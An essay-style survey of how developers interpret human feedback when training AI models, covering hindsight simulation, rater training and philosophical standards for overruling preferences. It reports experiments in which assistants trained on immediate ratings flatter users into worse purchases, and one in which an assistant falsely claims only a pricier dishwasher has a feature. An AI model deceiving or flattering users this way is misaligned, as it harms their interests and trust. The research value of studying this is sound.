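When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average score for purchases fell to −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but purchases scored 0.18. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B.

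| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given straight after the conversation did not distinguish between the two assistants, although one left people far worse off. This is stronger evidence than the simulated results because the ratings came from people, but the shopping task was artificial and each participant did it only once.

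The simulation also removes the assistant's incentive to make the rater too hopeful, which can raise its score when she has to predict the outcome. In Liang's method, the program that simulates the outcome does not read the conversation, so nothing the assistant says can change the forecast of what a given purchase will lead to. The forecast may still be wrong. When the small assistant model simulated its own outcomes, the purchase score was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the result with immediate feedback.

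Hindsight can mislead when the customer learns only part of what happened. In the main experiments, the customer found out only about the item they bought. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and, looking back, would find that the racks adjusted as promised. The purchase scores 0.81, and the customer's rating does not reflect the missing 0.19. Liang and colleagues describe this as a failure of partial hindsight, which they warn may still reward an assistant for concealing prices. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they could not discover that a suitable item had been available.

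Hindsight also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping the simulation early shrinks steadily as the simulation gets longer. If each month counts for 90 percent as much as the month before, a simulation that stops after 12 months can miss up to a quarter of the largest possible difference between two outcomes, and one that stops after 24 months can miss up to 7 percent. A simulation for the tired woman would have to run long enough to include her diagnosis and recovery. It would also have to predict her illness correctly, whereas simulating the shop only required looking up a product in a table.

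Hindsight raises a further problem when a person's wants change. The customer's requirement in the shop example stays the same, but the woman whose assistant nudged her from reading to scrolling would favour the nudge in hindsight. A simulation can partly avoid this by describing the outcome to her before she has changed, so that she judges it by her current wants. The eight notions of alignment differ on whether those are the right wants to use.

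### Teaching raters the formula

All these methods take the votes as given and change how the developer interprets them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead trained raters to vote in a way that fits the developer's formula.

Their participants compared short clips from a delivery game in which the player lost a point for every move, gained one for every coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, so that going straight there scores 50 − 10 = 40. In the first clip, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. In the second, it makes three moves towards the goal and picks up no coins.

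| Way of judging a clip | First clip | Second clip | Better clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned in the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 | first |
| Shortfall from the best possible play | 40 − (−1 + 37) = 4 | 0 | second |

A person may judge by points or by shortfall, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong one can learn the wrong reward. The researchers taught ten people to judge by points and ten by shortfall, and left ten more untrained as a control. Each trained group's votes moved closer to the formula it was taught, but this did not always produce a better reward. Rewards learned from the shortfall group's votes led to near-perfect play more often than those learned from the control group's, while the points group's votes led to comparatively poor results.

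After learning a way of judging in the delivery game, participants rated clips from a different game, and only the points group still judged the way it had learned. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate shortfalls and then learning a new game had tired the others. They also tried changing only the question on the screen, which had significant effects for some formulas and settings but not for others.

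Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they do not try to change what people want, only how people express it. This distinction is reasonable in the game, because participants had no prior preference for coins and the researchers told them how many points each thing was worth before asking for preferences. Advice about tiredness is different, since raters have their own views on how much comfort matters. If a developer teaches them to count a benefit in six months as fully as one tonight, most of them may switch to answer B. Their votes would then fit the developer's formula closely, partly because the developer had taught them to weigh the benefits that way.

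A developer can avoid this by training raters to check whether an answer leaves out a common cause of fatigue, while letting them decide how much the omission matters. The developer can also ask questions that draw a rater's attention to the future without fixing how much weight she gives it. The same rater may vote differently when asked "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer will you be glad you had in six months?" But a developer who trains only on replies to the second question has chosen which of the rater's attitudes counts.

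### Coming back

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. Her reflective side decides whether to open a platform, but once she is using it, her impulsive side can keep her there after she has stopped getting anything she values from it. Time spent on the platform therefore depends on both sides, so her decision to come back is better evidence of what she reflectively wants.

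With invented numbers, suppose a woman gets 6 units of value from an evening's videos and each minute costs her 0.1 in lost time.

| Version of the app | Minutes per evening | Value to her on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Harder to put down | 50 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 70 if she opens it | 6 − 7 = −1, so she deletes it |
| Better videos, worth 9 to her | 45 | 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 |

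A developer who measures minutes of use would count both 50 and 45 as success, but the user is worse off in one case and better off in the other. The model also explains why someone might use an app more and more and then suddenly quit. Her use keeps rising while the app's value to her falls, and she quits when that value drops below zero.

However, returning is a coarse signal. The woman opens the original app and the 50-minute version equally often, although the second is worth a third as much to her. Her decision also depends on what else she could do. If the clinic closes, she may consult a chat assistant more often because it has become her only source of advice. The model also assumes that people decide to open the app after reflection, but a person who reaches for her phone out of habit returns for the same reason that she stays. Returning was part of the problem for people who believed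 in conspiracy theories and kept discussing them with Claude.

Preferring a person's reflective side to her impulsive side is also a choice of standard. Many people would make that choice because they identify with their plans more than with their lapses. But a very cautious person might plan too little pleasure and be glad that she sometimes acts on impulse.

### Correcting beliefs and correcting wants

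Most of these methods can correct either what a person believes or what she wants, depending on how a developer applies them.

| Method | When it corrects a belief | When it corrects a want |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting votes | the rater thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller | the judge counts a taste for reassurance as a bias |
| Modelling ignorance and temptation | Beth thinks the noodle shop is open | the program treats Alice's doughnut as a lapse |
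| Modelling what raters think the system did | the rater misses a security hole | never, if the features are factual |
| Hindsight | the customer thinks the television has 8K resolution | the rater judges by wants that the outcome gave her |
| Training raters | they learn to notice an omitted cause of fatigue | they learn how much tonight should count |
| Return behaviour | she learns from experience what the app is like | the developer counts her plans and ignores her impulses |

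People can check the corrections in the middle column against facts or logic. An engineer can look for the security hole, and anyone can find out whether the noodle shop is open. Showing that a developer has corrected a belief wrongly doesn't require a theory of well-being. Some of these facts, particularly forecasts of illness, are hard to establish, but people who disagree about them know what kind of evidence would settle the matter.

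The corrections in the last column need more than that. Researchers can establish that Alice planned to go to the café but went for doughnuts, that she does this often, and that she says afterwards that she regrets it. This evidence is relevant, and anyone who insists that the doughnut was her true preference has to explain it. But calling her choice a mistake also requires a judgement that her plan and her regret have more authority than what she chose at the shop door.

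A single vote can contain both kinds of error, and information can help to separate them. Suppose a developer tells the 100 raters the facts about anaemia, and the vote for answer A falls from 80 to 35. The 45 raters who switched had lacked a fact that mattered to them. The developer can correct for this by training on the informed votes, which turns A's lead of 1.39 into a deficit of 0.62. Some of the remaining 35 may still have a false belief, for instance that the test is painful, and more information may change a few of their votes. The rest know what the test is for and still prefer the comforting answer, so a developer who gives their votes less weight is not correcting a mistake about anaemia.

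## By what standard a preference may be overruled

A developer needs a standard other than factual accuracy to discount the votes of raters who know the facts and still choose answer A. Philosophers and economists have proposed several alternatives to an objective criterion of a person's interests, and most start from the person's own attitudes.

One disputed rating is enough to compare the standards for overruling a preference. Late one evening, a tired woman reads the facts about anaemia, compares two answers and chooses A. The next morning, after sleeping well, she makes the same comparison and chooses B. The developer has to decide whether to count the evening vote.

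### What a better-informed self would want

In 1982 the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly. As Loeb (1995) summarises it, a desire is rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". But vivid facts can change a desire without correcting it. A woman with good reason to want a medical test might stop wanting it if she pictured the needle every day.

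Both definitions also have the awkward consequence that a woman would not want a blood test, because if she knew all the facts she would already know whether she was anaemic. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this by asking what her informed self would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. If her informed self would recommend the test, answer B is better for her by a standard that comes from her own desires.

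David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks people's desires make things good for them should look beyond the desires those people actually have. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses his analogy with a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Enoch concludes that people who look to improved desires instead of actual ones are usually treating desires as evidence of a good that exists independently of them. If he is right, informed preference measures an objective criterion and doesn't replace it.

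Sobel replies that information gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she cannot have. Similarly, people who run ice cream tastings have tasters clear their palates between flavours, without deciding in advance which flavour the tasters ought to like. This is a good reason to correct what the woman believes about the test, but a weaker reason to imagine her calmer or more patient, because an exhausted person may fully understand both answers.

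### Extrapolated volition and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a version for AI systems in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the website LessWrong, compares it with the philosophers' accounts. A comment below the essay, apparently by Yudkowsky, explains the idea with the example of a person about to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. An accurate model of her decisions predicts that she will drink it. But if the system can separate her values from her beliefs, it can correct the false belief in the model, and the model then predicts that she would choose water. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this separation is impossible from behaviour alone, so the system would also need normative assumptions.

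The philosophers' accounts define what is good for a person, so one clear counterexample can refute them. Extrapolated volition is only a method for finding out what is good for people, and the essay points out that such a method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, fifteen years before his reply to Enoch, Sobel himself raised four objections to the idea of a fully informed adviser. The first is that people's outlooks change, so a person has many possible advisers, who may disagree. The essay's answer, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to have a system simulate many versions of the person and let them vote and trade, like a parliament. They would reach a decision, but it would depend on which versions were included. If most of them had lived for decades without a doctor, they might vote for reassurance.

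In his second and third objections, Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. An adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before the next and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubts that the remembered lives would seem as they did at the time, and that the adviser would stay sane. Members of the parliament don't need to forget anything, because each has lived only one life, but none of them can compare all the lives. The comment questions whether living a life is the best way to judge it. A heroin addict thinks heroin is wonderful, and a good adviser should know this without treating it as a reason to supply heroin.

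The last objection is that an adviser with a perfect mind might think the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be after severe brain damage. The comment suggests building an adviser that doesn't judge the person's life by how far it falls below the adviser's own. The essay leaves the objection open.

Rosati asks why the woman should care what such an adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how the woman's illness affects her sister. If the woman has little empathy, the adviser's wishes may be as irrelevant to her as a chocolate lover's order is to someone who hates chocolate. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate very different lives and still have a personality of its own from which to choose between them.

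Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, replies that these arguments apply only if the adviser knows everything. We could instead ask what the woman would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. That question also helps with another of Sobel's points, quoted by Murphy (1999), that the limits these theories remove fundamentally shape what we value. Comfort, for example, matters to the woman partly because she doesn't know what is wrong with her. A developer could come close to Norlin's version by giving raters the relevant facts and time to think. But that version overrules fewer votes, since some people will still choose A.

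*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) concludes that such theories face serious conceptual and practical problems but are more plausible than their critics say. For training AI systems, the main practical problem is that a developer cannot ask a person's fully informed self what it would prefer. The developer has to guess, and may choose whatever they already think is good for people.

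### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that full information is sometimes unavailable even in principle. In her best-known example, you can become a vampire. All the vampires you ask are delighted to be vampires, but you can't know beforehand what it is like, and the change itself may be what makes them like it. Her main real-life case is having a first child. A person who doesn't want children may love being a parent, and the reason may be that parenthood has changed what she cares about.

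An adviser who has had the experience therefore speaks for someone who wants different things, while an adviser who hasn't is missing a relevant fact. Whichever way the woman chooses, she may end up well informed and glad of her choice. This conflict divided the eight notions of alignment, and here better information cannot resolve it. Paul suggests that people can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

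Reward learning assumes that one answer is worth more to a person than another, and that enough data will show which. But if someone asks an assistant whether to have a child, there may be no fact about which answer is worth more to her until she chooses. An assistant that reliably encourages people toward one choice would then be deciding what kind of person they become.

### Whether information undoes adaptation

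Information restores some adapted wants but not others. In the town that lost its clinic, the number of people preferring answer B fell from 70 in 100 to 30. Suppose a guaranteed appointment and a leaflet about anaemia bring it back to 55. The remaining 15 who once preferred B know as much as their neighbours but no longer want the test. Brandt's procedure may not change their minds because, like the fox, they may have lost the want without making any factual error.

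Sobel's requirement that a person have an accurate idea of what each option would be like could do more. A woman who clearly remembered having energy might want it again. If she has been tired since childhood, she would have to experience good health to meet the requirement, and a year of it might change her preferences as well as inform them.

An ideal adviser might even recommend adaptation. Railton's adviser considers the woman's actual circumstances, so if the clinic will never reopen, the adviser may want her to stop wanting a doctor, because the wish only makes her unhappy. That could be good advice, but a developer who trains on it will treat her contentment as evidence that she needs nothing more.

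### A ranking that uses only choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without an imaginary self. They respect choices because they are choices, and not because they reveal some deeper aim. In their model, a choice situation consists of a set of available options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is something that may affect the choice but that the evaluator considers irrelevant to the value of the options, such as their order or the time of day. C(X, d) contains the options that the person is willing to choose in that situation. The evaluator first decides which situations to admit, and then ranks the options by a relation called P*:

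x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any admitted situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available

In other words, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when she could have x. For the tired woman, the result depends on which situations the developer includes.

| Admitted situations | What she chooses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Evening and morning | A in the evening, B in the morning | none |
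| Morning only | B | B above A |
| Evening only | A | A above B |

Suppose a third answer advises her to buy an expensive detox kit, and she never picks it, morning or evening, when A or B is available. Both A and B then rank above it, even if the developer counts her choices from both times of day. The developer can train the model to avoid the third answer without ranking A against B.

With one vote for each answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A and B the same score, so a slightly friendlier version of A would score higher than B. Bernheim and Rangel's approach treats A and B as unranked rather than equally good, and the friendlier version would still be unranked against B as long as she chose it in the evening and B in the morning.

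P* cannot rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Any option that the person chooses in an admitted situation counts as possibly the best of the options available there. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking that treats chosen options this way can rank more pairs. In simple cases like this one, the rule amounts to requiring that her evening self and her morning self agree.

The word "never" makes the rule hard to apply to ratings. If a rater records the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error in ten ratings is 65 percent, and a single error can remove a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel assume the evaluator already knows what the person is willing to choose, but a developer would first have to remove random errors, perhaps by taking the rater's usual choice in each condition.

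The developer also has to decide whether exhaustion is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the outcome, because food is worth more to a hungry person. If the developer wants to know which answer is better in general, the woman's exhaustion is an ancillary condition. But if she will read the answer when she is exhausted, "comfort in the evening" and "advice in the morning" are different options, and her two choices don't conflict.

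### Striking out a choice without judging it

Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices a person makes when she misperceives her options, for example because she overlooked something, misremembered it, or mispredicted where a choice would lead. Suppose someone chooses one option when a researcher describes both aloud, but the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we will trust the first choice without needing to know which option is better.

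A developer could do the same by asking the woman, after each vote, what the two answers had advised. If she thought in the evening that B told her to go to hospital at once, she was comparing A with advice that B did not give. The developer can discard that vote and rank B above A. The developer has to apply the same test to the morning vote, and should set the pass mark before looking at which answer each vote favours. Otherwise, the test could become a way of removing votes for A.

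If she understood both answers in the evening and cared more about comfort, this rule gives no reason to remove her vote. It also gives no reason to overrule most impatient choices. Some people trust a choice made in advance because temptation is far away, while others think that a person fully appreciates a reward only when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot show which view is right. Asking the woman beforehand which of her choices to follow doesn't show this either, because her answer is another choice made far from the reward. The developer would need another reason to give that answer priority.

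They do think evidence about the brain can justify disregarding choices made in some tempting situations. They argue that after repeated use of an addictive drug, cues associated with the drug make a brain system that predicts rewards malfunction, so they would rely on choices the user makes when those cues are absent. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as in severe dementia, they would rely on the choices of similar people whose reasoning is intact.

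The procedure does little to correct for adaptation. If people in the town understand both answers and choose A in every admitted situation, A ranks above B. Admitting choices from before the clinic closed would remove that ranking but would not place B above A.

### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Economists often try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that such a preference always exists. They discuss an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong. By contrast, when a household pays more than it needs to for identical energy, paying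 the higher price is clearly the mistake.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" argues that reconstructing preferences assumes an "inner rational agent", trapped in a psychological shell, who already has consistent preferences. In its example, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the one displayed more prominently. Removing Joe's limitations therefore need not reveal a stable preference.

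The same could be true of the woman. She might feel drawn to comfort in the evening and to the test in the morning without being mistaken either time. This is most plausible when, by her own standards, the two options matter almost equally. For many people, though, one evening's comfort matters far less than months of avoidable illness, so their morning vote probably reflects what they care about more.

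The criticism has less force against Bernheim and Rangel. Infante and colleagues liken the removal of suspect choices to purification, but Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that the remaining choices will agree. Their method produces no ranking if those choices conflict. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies to Infante and colleagues by distinguishing good reasoning from consistency among attitudes. Developers could then adjust a person's attitudes until they were consistent, without supposing that an inner agent already held the consistent ones. But there may be several ways to do this. The woman's attitudes would become consistent if she gave up either the wish for comfort or the wish for a test.

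The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom they also criticize, thinks preferences are only evidence of well-being, and are good evidence when people are self-interested, well informed and free from distortions such as inattention or addiction. This explains why a developer may discount some votes more easily than others. But the developer still needs a theory of well-being to say what the votes are evidence of.

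### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of people's preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to act as a good assistant should. They also warn developers not to confuse judging whether an answer meets a particular standard with preferring it overall. On a rating form, developers could therefore ask raters whether an answer mentions the common treatable causes of fatigue, as well as which answer they prefer.

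Suppose patients, doctors and developers agree that a health assistant should mention such causes, be kind and leave the decision to the user. Answer A fails the first requirement, however much the woman likes it. Answer B may fail the second. A warm answer that also recommends a blood test would meet all three, and many raters might prefer it to A and B if the developer offered it. If she declines the test, the assistant accepts her decision. Doctors similarly have a duty to tell patients about a treatment whether or not the patients will want it.

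This makes it possible to reject answer A without deciding whether the test is in her interest. But the negotiators have preferences too. In the town without a clinic, people may expect so little of health advice that they agree on a low standard. A company may have more influence over the negotiations than its users do. Even fair negotiators could disagree about how firmly to mention anaemia to someone who has said she would rather not know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as part of a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

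### Paternalism, and the alternative of leaving ratings alone

One could also let the evening vote stand. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes Sugden's attempt to replace utilitarianism as the basis of economics with contractarianism, which looks for arrangements that each person could accept. Sugden cares about people's opportunities to get what they want, even if their wants are unstable. On this view, the woman can have reassurance in the evening and advice in the morning without anyone having to discover which she truly prefers.

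The objection to overruling her holds even if the developer is right that the test would be good for her, because she has a claim to run her own life. A developer who turns her vote for comfort into support for B uses her feedback to build something she asked not to have, and she can't argue with a correction that nobody has told her about. Infante and colleagues describe Hausman and Brynn Welch's distinction between rational persuasion, which leaves a person in control of her choice, and exploiting flaws in her thinking, which reduces her control even if it benefits her. An AI company can make such corrections for millions of people while knowing little about each of them, and may profit from some of the results. The people most likely to notice its mistakes are those whose objections it has decided to discount.

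The main reply is that leaving the ratings alone also favours some preferences over others. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who defend mild forms of paternalism, argue that if cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is most prominent, the director influences them however she arranges the food. Similarly, a developer who collects ratings minutes after each answer gives more influence to people's immediate feelings. Suppose everyone votes as the woman does, but people use the assistant mostly at night and leave nine evening votes for every morning vote. Evening preferences then get nine times the weight of morning ones, though nobody decided that they should. Answer A gets 90 percent of the votes and leads by ln 9, or about 2.2, in the learned reward.

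This reply shows that no way of collecting ratings is neutral, but not that the developer should choose whatever seems best for people. The developer could instead weight evening and morning votes equally, publish the rule and let users change how the assistant treats them. Infante and colleagues also find a tension in the argument of Sunstein and Thaler, who start with customers who have no settled preferences. They want the director to make these customers better off by the customers' own judgement, but that requires preferences that don't depend on the display. Thoma (2020) asks a similar question about how welfare economics can keep its anti-paternalist ideal when people's choices change for reasons that seem irrelevant.

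The paternalism objection is also weaker when a vote affects other people. The woman has authority over her own blood test, but much less over what an assistant should tell a stranger with the same symptoms. When a developer discounts a paid annotator's vote, nobody loses control of their own medical decisions. The objection is strongest when an assistant learns from one user's feedback how to treat that user, or keeps urging the test on someone who has understood the risk and refused.

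### The evening vote under each standard

| Standard | What happens to the evening vote for A | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | it counts, as does the morning vote for B | nothing more |
| Harsanyi's true preferences | it gives way to the morning vote if exhaustion is a bad state for choosing | which state of mind is best for a rational choice |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | it counts if her wish for comfort would survive vivid facts and logic | how the facts would change her wishes |
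| Railton's adviser | it counts if her informed self would want her to choose A | what that self would want |
| Extrapolated volition, with a parliament | it counts if the simulated versions of her settle on A | how to simulate them and which ones get a seat |
| Bernheim and Rangel | it leaves A and B unranked, unless she misunderstood an answer that evening | whether she understood both answers each time |
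| Sugden's opportunities | it stands as what she wanted that evening | whether she can still get both kinds of answer |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | it does not excuse answer A for leaving out a treatable cause | which standards people have agreed on |

If she had also chosen A in the morning, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank A above B, and a developer who used Harsanyi's standard would have little reason to discount her vote. Railton's adviser might still recommend the test. Under the negotiated standard for a health assistant, A would still be a poor answer, but the assistant would have to accept her refusal.
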